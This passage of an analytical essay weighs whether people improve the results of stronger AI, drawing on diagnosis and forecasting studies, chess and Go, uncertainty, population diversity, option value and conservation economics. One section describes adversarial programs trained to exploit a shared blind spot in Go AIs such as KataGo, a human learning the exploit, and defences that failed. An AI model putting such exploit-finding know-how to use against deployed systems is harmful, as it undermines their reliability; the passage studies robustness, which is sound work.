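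Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, and all five together outperformed 85% of physicians. Adding one physician's list of diagnoses still improved every model, though it improved the best model least. When a model's list didn't include the correct diagnosis, an individual physician's list did in 30% to 38% of cases, usually ranked first. A group of five physicians included it in 55% to 65%. When both members of a pair were wrong, two models chose the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did.

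The argument for human difference depends on this pattern. It comes from independent answers combined by a rule, whereas the physicians who gained almost nothing from GPT-4 were free to ignore its answers. The two studies used different cases and measures, so comparing them doesn't prove that the way answers were combined caused the difference in results, but it fits what Berger and colleagues found.

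Zöller and colleagues say that the improvement is probably an upper limit on what hospitals could expect. Editors had selected the cases for teaching, which may explain why physicians listed the correct diagnosis only about half the time. The models are also old, and the best of them missed the diagnosis completely in 34% of cases, which left a physician many errors to correct. No one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Since the best model gained least, a repeat might well find a smaller effect.

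### Forecasts and market prices

There are more recent tests in forecasting, where researchers usually compare AI with the price on a *prediction market*. Traders there buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and costs 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. The price combines many people's information, which makes it harder to beat than one person's forecast, though some traders may use AI themselves.

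The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared error of the probabilities. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several AI agents search the news separately and another resolves their disagreements. On ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, the system scored 0.108, statistically tied with the 0.111 scored by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The general public scored 0.145. The researchers then looked for the best mixture of the system's forecasts and market prices on two sets of questions. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) ran a similar test with 2026 models on 144 questions that opened in September 2026.

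| Questions | AI alone | Market alone | Mixture | How much larger the weaker side's typical error was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions, 2025 | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | Market, about 13% |
| Heavily traded markets, 2025 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | AI, about 7% |
| ForecastGym, 2026 (best model in main test) | 0.217 | 0.176 | 0.179 | AI, about 11% |

The last column compares the two sides' typical errors, measured as the square roots of their Brier scores. The weaker side helped only where the two were nearly equal. Where the gap was 11% or 13%, the researchers detected no benefit from including the weaker side. Three sets of questions are too few to show exactly how large a gap stops it from helping, but there is a reason to expect that a small one is enough.

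Forecasts of the same event share most of their error. The mixing weights that Alur and colleagues report imply that the AI's errors and the market's correlated at a little over 0.8 in both tests. Adding a weaker forecaster helps only if this correlation is below the ratio of the stronger forecaster's typical error to the weaker one's, which was about 0.94 for the heavily traded markets and 0.88 for the ForecastBench questions. So including the market's forecast should have helped a little even on the ForecastBench questions, but only by about 0.0005 on the Brier score. An error in estimating the weights can easily worsen the score by more than that.

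The first row of the table is the closest test of whether people improve the results of stronger AI, because the AI in that row beat the market. Adding market prices to that AI's forecasts did not improve them. Superforecasters' forecasts, which the mixture did not include, were about as good as the AI's on those questions and might have added more.

ForecastGym also used an AI judge to examine the cases in which models trailed the market badly. The judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information that the models hadn't seen as to information they had misread. For one album, the search results contained projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while traders were 99% sure that it would pass 50,000. It sold 61,000. The evidence was probably in sales-tracking data that search engines don't index. The traders' advantage here was better information rather than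 a different way of thinking, and the owner of an AI system could close much of the gap by paying for the data.

Like people who can override AI, AI systems that can override people can give too little weight to a better forecast. When Tao and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the market price, its forecast moved only about halfway towards that price. Its score improved by 0.018 but remained 0.010 worse than the market's.

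Two other studies from 2026 show that whether people improve the results depends heavily on the people and the question. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average of several models' forecasts had about twice the market's Brier score, a measure of error, although an earlier study had found models about as accurate as a human crowd. The paper attributes the difference to the earlier crowd having made one round of guesses with no stake in being right, whereas traders bet repeatedly and respond to news and to one another. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports that mixing a model's forecast with the market price improved accuracy on a narrower question, whether company executives would mention a given word on an earnings call.

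*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews a large field experiment in retail in which fully automated forecasts of demand did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short. At least for short-term forecasts, this is evidence against the argument that people should be kept in the economy because they help most when the future is uncertain. One possible explanation for the result is that people see patterns in noise and adjust forecasts they should leave alone.

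### Chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that could beat them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. In May 1998, Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. A month later, they drew 3–3 in León, Spain, with both allowed to consult a computer during play. Kasparov attributed the draw to the computers cancelling his advantage in calculation.

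In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that teams of people and machines had dominated even the strongest computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters with strong machines. They were skilled at deciding which positions each program should examine and which program to believe when the programs differed.

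Chess computers were already far stronger than people by then. In June 2005 the computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, by 5½ to ½. That score, 92%, corresponds to a gap of about 420 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players. So people who had almost no chance of beating a machine could still improve its play, provided they were directing several programs and not just replacing a program's moves with their own. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared conventional, mixed and computer-only tournaments in a 2023 paper and found that skill at ordinary chess didn't predict success in the other two kinds.

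There is much less evidence about when people stopped helping. Teams of people and programs still did well in online freestyle chess events in the early 2010s. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat the leading program Stockfish by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws. Today's best programs are rated around 700 points above the best human player, although the scales don't match exactly because people and programs rarely play each other. If Anyone Builds It cites no games or tournament for its claim that a person now makes a program play worse.

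Correspondence chess provides some indirect evidence. Its international federation lets players consult programs and gives them days for each move, yet the great majority of games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. If both sides' programs hardly ever make a losing mistake, a person has almost nothing to correct. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so programs could improve by playing millions of games against themselves until few errors remained, but most business decisions don't allow this kind of practice.

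### Go

In the board game Go, people have beaten programs far stronger than they were. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016, and later programs were stronger still. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading open program. Amateurs could beat this new program, but it won more than 90% of its games against KataGo by creating a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The same approach worked against other top programs.

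This supports the claim that AI systems can share a serious weakness that ordinary testing doesn't reveal. The programs had all learned by playing against copies of themselves, so they had little experience of positions that rarely arise in such games. A user who compared two programs' judgements of these positions could have found both confidently wrong.

Pelrine's success against KataGo is weaker support for the value of human judgement, because another program found the weakness and people then learned to use it. As KataGo's opponent, Pelrine could also steer the game towards positions it misjudged. Those positions rarely came up in normal games, so a person advising KataGo would rarely have had anything to correct. The result is more relevant to jobs where somebody is trying to make the AI fail, such as detecting fraud, than to ordinary forecasting or diagnosis.

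KataGo's developers added examples of the weakness to its training. In 2024 researchers, several of them from the original team, tested this defence and two others, one of which used a different architecture. Newly trained attackers still won most of their games against all three, so a second program from a similar training process may be a poor check in such cases.

### How far ahead AI can be

For the tie-breaking rule, a short calculation gives the point at which people stop helping. Suppose each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, and that their errors are independent. The rule gives the correct answer if both people are right, or if one of them and the AI are:

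accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)a

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if

a < p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

| Each person is right | People help only if AI is right less than |
|---|---|
| 55% | 60% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

People who know a subject well can therefore help an AI that makes several times fewer errors than they do. People who are barely better than chance can help only an AI that is nearly as bad. Shared errors narrow the gap in accuracy at which people can still help. In the data of Berger and colleagues, the AI was right 77% of the time and people roughly 69%. If their errors had been independent, the rule would have been right about 80% of the time. The disagreement figures suggest that the rule was right about 77% of the time, so shared errors removed nearly all of the gain over the AI alone.

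The rule gives a person's vote the same weight as the AI's. A rule that weights each source by its record, like the one for the medical cases, would give the person less influence as the AI improved and would rarely make the results worse.

Researchers have tested few of these tasks with 2026 models. ForecastGym used them, but they were weaker than the market, so it tested whether AI improves people's forecasts. The most relevant forecasting result on whether people improve a stronger AI is still the 2025 test in which Bridgewater's system beat the market. No test seems to have added independent human judgements to a stronger 2026 system on forecasts, diagnoses or the week-long projects that the leading systems now take on.

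## Uncertainty that more intelligence does not remove

An AI system that beat every human forecaster would still sometimes be wrong about the future, because some causes of uncertainty have little to do with how well a forecaster thinks. Greater intelligence reduces some of these causes much more than others.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | What greater intelligence does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Two illnesses that only a blood test can tell apart | Reads existing data better and picks better tests |
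| Chance with known odds | A fair die | Nothing |
| Chaos | The weather a month from now | Extends forecasts slightly |
| Processes without a shortcut | Wolfram's Rule 30 | Runs the process faster |
| Local knowledge held by many people | A shipper who knows of an empty hold | Gathers more of it, if people share it |
| Futures that depend on forecasts | Which road will be clear tonight | Helps until rivals are as intelligent |
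| Listed outcomes without measurable odds | Whether a new kind of business will succeed | Improves judgement but supplies no odds |
| Outcomes nobody has listed | Refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer | Makes the list longer, but can't show that it is complete |

### Missing data and chance

If two illnesses cause the same rash, are equally common among patients who have it, and can be told apart only by a blood test, then without the test even the best possible doctor or AI will name the right illness only half the time. A more intelligent doctor or AI may be able to work out which test to order, or find information in data that others think useless. In 2018, researchers at Google showed that a neural network could usually predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known was possible. It is therefore hard to know whether an answer is missing from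 the data or everyone has overlooked it.

When data are missing, either a person or a machine can solve the problem by collecting them. The traders who beat AI forecasts of an album's sales probably had better sales figures, which the AI's owner could have bought.

Chance with known odds is different, because there is no more information to collect. If an event has a 70% chance on each occasion, a perfect forecaster says 70% every time and gets an average Brier score of 0.21. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight called this *risk* and noted that grouping cases removes most of it. An insurer of 10,000 houses, each with an independent 1% chance of a fire in a year, can expect about 100 fires, give or take 10, so it can set a premium without knowing which houses will burn.

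However, much of what people call chance is missing data. Past results don't help anyone predict a roulette wheel, but in 1961 the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon used a small computer in Las Vegas to estimate where the ball would land from the timing of the ball and the wheel. Only quantum events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, seem to be random no matter what anyone measures.

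### Chaos and processes without a shortcut

In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences in starting conditions grow until the outcomes are completely different. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once the initial error has grown a hundredfold, which takes 13 days. Measuring the starting weather ten times as accurately adds less than seven days, and measuring it a million times as accurately adds 40. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real limit is stricter, because errors in small eddies double faster than errors in large storms. Day-to-day forecasts would then fail after two or three weeks, however good the instruments were.

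Chaos makes details harder to predict than averages, though. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Physicists have also steadied chaotic lasers with small, well-timed nudges, so a capable AI might control some things it can't predict.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than running every step. The growth of money at 3% annual interest is reducible, because one formula gives the total after 50 years, 4.38 times the starting sum. Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible process is Rule 30, a row of black and white cells that changes step by step. A cell turns black if either its left neighbour was black or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black, but not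 both. When the row starts with a single black cell, that cell's colours run black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continue to look random. Wolfram did not prove that no shortcut gives the colour at a distant step, and in 2019 he offered a prize to anyone who could settle the question.

Many questions about an irreducible process still have easy answers. For example, about half of the colours in that sequence are black, as far as anyone has computed. A machine can also simulate a process faster than it happens in the world and read off the result. Simulation fails when the process involves too much of the world for any computer to hold.

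Neither chaos nor irreducibility gives people an advantage, since people can't predict these systems either. *A Gödelian Way of thinking about limits to AI*, a student's essay on the forum LessWrong, uses related theorems about what programs can't settle to propose that AI will always leave gaps for people to fill with their varied values and experience. But those theorems show only that no single method answers certain questions for every program. They don't identify any business or scientific question that a person would answer and AI wouldn't. They would also limit people, unless the human brain does something that no computer can, a claim that the essay mentions but few scientists accept.

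### Local knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner would fail even with unlimited ability to calculate, because much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and never reaches the planner. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty or half-empty holds of cargo ships. Statistics can't capture this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in important ways. A planner's table might record 40 tonnes of free space in Rotterdam, while the shipper knows that most of it is in a hold that smells of fish. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) makes the same point about planning by computer, since the data do not start out as a complete table and people's wants and opportunities change while the planner is working.

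Prices solve part of the problem. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing about the closure.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the main objection to applying Hayek's argument to AI, which is that powerful AI can write down local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and process far more of it, so control may move to the centre. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find the early evidence largely fits. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can study experts' decisions and write out the unstated knowledge behind them as steps a novice can follow, which is one way control could move to the centre.

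AI can also spread knowledge in the other direction, for example by giving a café manager the marketing and purchasing skills of the chain's head office. Some knowledge may also remain inaccessible to AI for a while. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a reply by Collins and Thorne, who argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgement formed in conversation within small, closed groups. Language models can't currently access those conversations.

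Hayek's argument supports having many observers in many places, but the observers need not be people. A thousand copies of one model, each running a warehouse with its own cameras and notes, would also hold knowledge that no central system has. According to *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), any single mind, whatever its capacity, can detect only some of the mistakes in its predictions. A copy in another place would be as much help as a person in finding more of them.

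People have better access to their own wants and to whatever they keep private, but this advantage is smaller than it seems. Knight observed that a producer can predict the wants of a large group of buyers more accurately than each buyer can predict his own, because unexpected changes in individual buyers' wants cancel out.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

If a navigation app tells every driver that the coast road is clear, the road jams. A clever forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose 10,000 people would visit a beach if nobody forecast the crowd, and 500 of them stay away for every 1,000 visitors forecast. A forecast of 6,667 will come true, because 10,000 − 0.5 × 6,667 ≈ 6,667. But if everyone stays at home when the forecast is above 6,000 and everyone comes when it is 6,000 or below, no public forecast can be right, whoever makes it.

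Greater intelligence helps a forecaster make more accurate predictions, but it helps rivals too. A trader with the only good AI system may profit for years, but if all the trader's competitors have the same system, prices will already reflect its predictions. When opponents can work out what someone will do, the best choice is often to be unpredictable, as it is for a footballer taking a penalty.

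### No odds and no list

Many people use "Knightian uncertainty" for any complete surprise, but Knight mainly meant cases so unusual that nobody can group them with similar ones and count how often each outcome occurs, such as a manufacturer judging whether a new product will sell. He treated events that nobody expected at all as a further factor. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on AI risk, also separates the two, and uses "radical uncertainty", a term from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, for cases where nobody can think of all the relevant events. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds a middle category, *ambiguity*, for unknown odds that somebody could in principle find out.

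Many economists doubt that it matters when the odds are unknown, because anyone who has to choose will act as if they had assigned some. A trader who prices a contract on whether a war will break out, for example, has in effect named a probability. Knight partly agreed. He wrote that in a single case considered alone, it makes no practical difference whether anyone can measure the odds. In *Knightian Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that uncertainty without measurable odds is real. He discusses the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

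A machine can follow that rule. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a program repeatedly chooses between two options whose chances of paying out change at every step in a way it can't learn. It knows only that the first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. It always picks the second, which guarantees a payout at least 40% of the time on average, even after a run in which the first has paid more often. So people aren't needed just because the odds are unknown. Longer reasoning may not help either. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) predicts that extra reasoning steps will make a model's answers worse when it can't tell how reliable its own starting beliefs are, though they often help when the answer depends on information it can obtain.

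Outcomes that nobody has listed are harder to deal with. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930 without considering damage to the ozone layer, which scientists first proposed in 1974. A more intelligent chemist might have found the danger earlier by working out how chlorine reacts in the upper atmosphere, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that AI agents that experiment and simulate will reduce people's advantage in handling unforeseen cases like this. But nobody can show that a list of possible outcomes is complete, because any missing items are ones that nobody has thought of.

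Knight wrote in 1921 that there are two basic ways to reduce uncertainty: grouping cases and making use of differences between people. He wrote that people differ in which kinds of situations they foresee well, and that some enjoy taking chances that others refuse. He had no reason at the time to ask whether machines could differ in the same ways.

### Why shared risk rewards variety

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) gives a clear mathematical reason for a population to vary. It seeks to explain why animals and people often choose at random in experiments where one option is better on average. In its model, each individual lives for one period, chooses once between two actions, and has offspring that behave as it did.

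Take a version in which condition A occurs with probability 0.7 and condition B otherwise. Everyone faces the same condition. Individuals who prepared for it triple in number, and the others vanish. If a share f prepares for A, the population multiplies by 3f when A occurs and by 3(1 − f) when B does. Over many periods A occurs about 70% of the time, so the average growth in logarithms is

ln 3 + 0.7 ln f + 0.3 ln(1 − f)

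This is highest where 0.7/f equals 0.3/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.7. The population then grows about 1.63 times per period.

| Share preparing for A | Average result in one period | Long-run growth per period |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 1.40 |
| 99% | 2.09 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 2.10 | 0 (dies out at the first B) |

The two columns of results differ because growth multiplies from one period to the next. If everyone prepares for A, the population has a 2.8% chance of surviving ten periods and growing to 59,049 times its original size. The average over all possibilities is 1,668 times the original size, even though the population almost always goes extinct. If 70% prepare for A, the population grows to 131 times its original size in a typical ten periods, with seven As and three Bs.

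The result depends on the risk being shared. If each individual faced a separate 70% chance of A, everyone should prepare for A, and a large population would grow by a factor of 2.1 each period. For odds of 60 to 40, Brennan and Lo calculate that a population with separate risks grows 17.6% faster per generation than one with a shared risk, and is about 3,325 times as large after 50 generations. Farmers therefore gain more from planting different crops, because drought is a shared risk, than from cooking on different stoves, because kitchen fires are mostly separate risks.

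Variety also helps only when preparing for the wrong condition greatly reduces growth. If individuals who prepared for the right condition triple in number, then by Brennan and Lo's general formula, variety helps only if those who prepared for the wrong one multiply by less than about 1.29. Above that, everyone should prepare for A. Long-run growth is only one possible goal. As Brennan and Lo note, Paul Samuelson objected that it suits only investors with one particular attitude to risk. It is a more natural goal for a population that can't start again once it has died out.

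### Identical systems can spread their bets

The individuals in Brennan and Lo's model can all be identical. In the population that grows fastest, each prepares for A with probability 0.7, so their choices differ only by chance. AI systems could do the same. If 1,000 copies of one model each draw a random number between 0 and 1 and prepare for A when it is below 0.7, about 700 will prepare for A, give or take 14. If one owner runs all the copies, it can assign exactly 700 to prepare for A.

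Language models don't spread out like this on their own, as their near-identical choices in Parikh's census showed, but a system that needs a random choice can use a random-number generator.

Incentives are a bigger obstacle. Each company has the best chance of surviving a given period if it prepares for A, so 1,000 companies whose AI systems each maximise that company's expected profit would all prepare for A and fail together at the first B. Somebody would have to instruct the systems to vary their choices. Human managers face the same incentive, but their choices vary somewhat without instruction because they disagree and misjudge the odds. However, nothing makes those choices settle near 70 to 30.

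When the odds are known, human variety adds nothing that a random-number generator couldn't. The case for human variety therefore holds only if AI systems all misjudge the odds in the same way.

Suppose every AI system believes that A has a 95% chance when the true figure is still 70%. If they randomise on that belief, growth falls from 1.63 to 1.18 per period. Suppose also that people run a tenth of the economy and make an even worse mistake, thinking that A has only a 30% chance. On their own, their growth would be 1.16. But because their mistake is in the opposite direction, the whole economy's growth rises to 1.44. This assumes that the survivors share out their gains, so that people start each period with a tenth of the resources. Without sharing, neither group would help the other grow.

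The AI systems could get most of this benefit without people if they allowed for the possibility of being wrong. If they made a tenth of their choices by tossing a coin between A and B, growth would be 1.38. This works because they already know that B is possible. If a condition C that no AI system has thought of can also occur, choosing randomly between A and B won't prepare anyone for it. A person who happens to be ready for C, through habit, stubbornness or an unusual upbringing, could then be useful. How much a society should spend to keep such people in reserve is a separate question.

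### What would show a shared error

Separately trained AI systems may agree because they are right. Evidence of a shared error would be that they are confidently wrong in the same direction on questions whose answers later become known. If the systems are each 95% confident in the same answers to 20 unrelated questions, and that confidence is justified, they should be wrong about once. They would be wrong six or more times by bad luck only about 1 time in 3,000. The questions must be unrelated, because the systems could get 20 questions about one financial crisis wrong for the same reason.

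Spiro's three forecasting models, which all leaned too far towards "yes", are a modest real example. The Go programs that lost to attackers that were much weaker at ordinary play are a more dramatic one. Those losses also suggest another kind of test, in which researchers pay people or train programs to look for situations where several AI systems fail together.

These tests work least well for events that have never happened, because a tester can't observe 20 cases of them. Those are also the events that matter most to the argument. Knight thought that even unique cases show some regularity when grouped by almost any similarity, so a tester could pool an AI system's forecasts of many one-off events and check how often its 95% forecasts come true. The result would show whether the system is generally overconfident, but not which surprise it has failed to foresee.

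Researchers would also have to show that people do better on the questions the AI systems get wrong. They could collect cases in which several separately trained systems agreed on a wrong answer, then count how often independent people had the right one. The closest existing result is from Zöller and colleagues, who found that physicians sometimes supplied a diagnosis that a model had missed. That study counted the misses of one older model at a time, so it doesn't show how well people would do where all the best models fail.

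An unsigned blog post, *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?*, suggests that people could play a different role, revealing gaps in an AI system's model of the world when they act in ways it didn't predict. But a surprising human choice mainly reveals a gap in the system's model of people, and reveals little about its model of other things, such as the ozone layer. The post also concedes that people would lose this role if AI could simulate them accurately with few resources.

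### Whether people would be free of the error

AI systems learn much of what they know from human writing, so whether people share an AI's error depends on its source. If the error came from the writing, as the forecasting models' bias towards "yes" may have, people who read the same books will probably share it. If it came from a gap in the writing, people may avoid it where they have learned the missing knowledge from practice or conversation. If it came from the training method, as the Go programs' weakness did, people will usually not have it.

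Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that people have a more general advantage. They say AI predicts from past data and largely imitates it, while people can hold a theory that the data don't yet support and run experiments to test it, as people did with heavier-than-air flight.

In 1901 the Wright brothers' glider produced much less lift than published figures predicted, partly because a number for air pressure that many engineers had copied since the 18th century was about 50% too high. An AI system trained on the engineering books of 1900 would have learned the wrong number, but so did most human engineers, including the Wrights at first. The Wrights corrected it by measuring the forces on their own gliders, and then tested model wings in a wind tunnel. An AI system that can run its own experiments could have found the error in the same way.

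## Human diversity as an option worth keeping

If all AI systems might share an undiscovered mistake, people who would not make it are worth something even in years when nobody asks for their help. But a society has to pay for this reserve of people every year and may never need it. Economists studying parks and forests in the 1960s and 1970s worked out how to weigh this kind of cost against the benefit.

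### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, considered services that people use rarely and unpredictably, and that are costly or impossible to restart once they stop. His examples included national parks, hospitals and city transport. Suppose a hospital closes because its fees don't cover its costs. Thousands of healthy people nearby would gladly have paid a little each year to keep it available, but the owner had no income from them because they never used it. Weisbrod argued that a subsidy could be justified for such a service.

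Some later economists tied this kind of option value to people's dislike of risk, and found that it could be negative, since a fixed payment for something one may never want is itself a gamble. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher proposed a version that doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same idea by asking whether to cut through public forests for a ring road around Paris. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. Averaging leaves out the value of keeping the forest for now, since planners can still build the road later but can't restore the forest.

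Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this value as the difference between choosing after the facts are known and choosing now:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the later benefits of the two courses of action, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Suppose a road is worth 70, and the forest will be worth either 100 or 20, with equal chances. Planners who choose now compare 70 with an average of 60 and build the road. Planners who wait to learn the forest's value will keep it if it is worth 100 and build the road otherwise, for an average of 85. The option to wait is worth 15, so waiting is better if the loss from delay is less than 15.

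The value of keeping an option open can't be negative, because someone who learns first can still make the choice they would have made anyway. But it is zero unless the future is uncertain, at least one choice is hard to undo, and people will learn something useful in the meantime. Keeping an option open can also have unrecoverable costs, as the OECD points out for policy costs in general. For example, a country can't recover the money it spends training reserve pilots, whether or not it ever needs them.

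### A reserve of human expertise

Suppose a country's hospitals rely on AI for diagnosis. Keeping doctors who can diagnose without it costs $2 billion, and having them take over costs another $10 billion. There is a one in ten chance that the AI systems turn out to share a flaw, in which case the doctors save $40 billion.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Let the expertise lapse | 0 | 0 |
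| Have the doctors do the work from the start | 0.1 × 40 − 10 − 2 | −8 |
| Keep the doctors in reserve | 0.1 × (40 − 10) − 2 | 1 |
| Keep them in reserve when something else would catch half the cases | 0.05 × (40 − 10) − 2 | −0.5 |

A hospital manager who considered only the doctors' net value today would calculate −8 and dismiss them. But Fisher's formula values the option to call on them later at 3, and keeping that option costs 2, so it is worth keeping.

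The reserve is worth keeping only if the chance of a shared flaw is above one in fifteen, or if other safeguards would catch fewer than a third of the cases. Its value also depends on the hospitals noticing the flaw in time. If they did so in only six cases out of ten, the reserve would lose 0.2. They could improve their chances of noticing by having the doctors check a sample of the AI's diagnoses every month, which would also keep the doctors in practice.

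Whether the loss of expertise can be reversed matters just as much. Suppose the hospitals could dismiss the doctors and, if the flaw appeared, train new ones in time for a total cost of 25 instead of 10. Dismissing them would then be worth 0.1 × (40 − 25) = 1.5, more than the reserve is worth. Keeping the reserve is better only if rebuilding the expertise would cost more than 30.

A reserve of doctors can be worth keeping through a year in which it is expected to lose money. Suppose the chance of a shared flaw this year is one in twenty, so the reserve is expected to lose 0.5. By next year it will be clear whether the developers of a new generation of AI systems have all copied one design. If they have, the chance of a shared flaw will be one in five and the reserve will be worth 4. If they haven't, the chance will be zero and the hospitals can let the doctors go. If the two outcomes are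 equally likely, having that choice next year is worth 2 on average, which is more than the 0.5 it costs to keep the reserve this year.

Economists disagree about how general the principle is. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than most had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to move spending from one period to another. So a poor country that badly needs the 2 this year may be right to dismiss the doctors.

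### Choosing which differences to keep

No society could afford to keep every skill in practice, so it needs a way to choose. The economist Martin Weitzman worked on the same problem for endangered species. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, measures the diversity of a group by how unlike its members are. He starts with the distance between each pair of species, taken from differences in their DNA. The distance from one species to a group is the distance to its closest relative there, and the diversity V of a set S is

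V(S) = max over i of [V(S without i) + distance from i to the rest of S]

One measure of the diversity of a group of species is the total length of the branches in their family tree. A single crane species has a diversity of 680, its distance from the crane family's nearest outside relative. The whooping crane and the grey crowned crane are 371 apart, so together they have a diversity of 1,051. The Eurasian crane is only 29 from the whooping crane, so adding it brings the total to 1,080.

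This measure can favor protecting the safer of two species. Experts gave the whooping crane a 35% chance of dying out in the wild within fifty years and the sandhill crane a 1% chance. Yet a small improvement in the sandhill crane's chances of survival would add more than twice as much expected diversity as the same improvement in the whooping crane's, because the whooping crane has close relatives that are likely to survive and the sandhill crane has none.

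The two crowned cranes are a more extreme case. They are closely related to each other and only distantly related to all other cranes, and their chances of extinction are 19% and 6%. Moving one percentage point of survival probability from the more endangered species to the safer one lowers the chance that both survive from 76.14% to 76%, but it also lowers the chance that both die out from 1.14% to 1%. Losing both would end a whole line of descent, so the shift increases expected diversity.

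For human skills, the equivalent measure would be the distance between a skill and the nearest alternative that is sure to survive, which may be an AI system. An analyst who learned from the same books as the AI systems and reasons as they do adds little by this measure, even if few such analysts remain. Nobody has measured these distances. The natural first step would be to measure how strongly people's errors correlate with AI systems' errors on the same questions.

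Diversity isn't the only reason to save something, and saving it costs money. In Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, he combined these considerations in a ranking:

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is how distinct the species is, U is any other value it has, ΔP is how much a project would raise its chance of survival, and C is the project's cost. Pandas are cute and goats are useful, as Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) explains U. Here is the ranking applied to three human skills with invented numbers:

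| Skill | D | U | ΔP | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming on seasonal floodwater | 8 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Keeping accounts by hand | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Running a power grid by hand | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 |

With a budget of 3, a country would keep the first two skills. With 10, it would keep those in full and most of the third. Weitzman proved that the best conservation plan always has roughly this form, fully protecting some species, partially protecting at most one, and leaving the rest unprotected. Giving every skill a small grant would therefore be a mistake.

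The proof assumes that each extra point of survival probability costs the same. If the last points cost more than the first, it can be better to spread the money across species. The proof also assumes that species don't affect one another's survival. *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) shows that the ranking can reverse when they do. If a predator and its prey are about equally valuable, the prey should come first, because protecting it helps both. Human skills depend on one another in the same way. A surgeon who trains others does more to preserve surgical skill than an equally good one who doesn't, and neither can operate without an anaesthetist.

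### The corn blight of 1970

American farmers have experienced a large-scale failure of a shared component. Seed companies produce hybrid corn by crossing two inbred lines, and workers used to pull the tassels off the seed-bearing plants by hand to stop them pollinating themselves. From the early 1960s, companies saved this labour by using plants that "Texas" cytoplasm made male-sterile. (Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and corn inherits it from the mother plant.) By 1970, 85% to 90% of the country's corn had Texas cytoplasm, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

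Southern corn leaf blight was a minor fungal disease until a new strain appeared that severely damaged corn with Texas cytoplasm. The strain began spreading in the southeastern states in late February 1970 and had reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. The crop came in about 700 million bushels, or 15%, below the government's July forecast, though drought caused part of the shortfall. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) puts the loss at $1 billion. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) estimates it at 16% of the crop, or about $8 billion in current terms.

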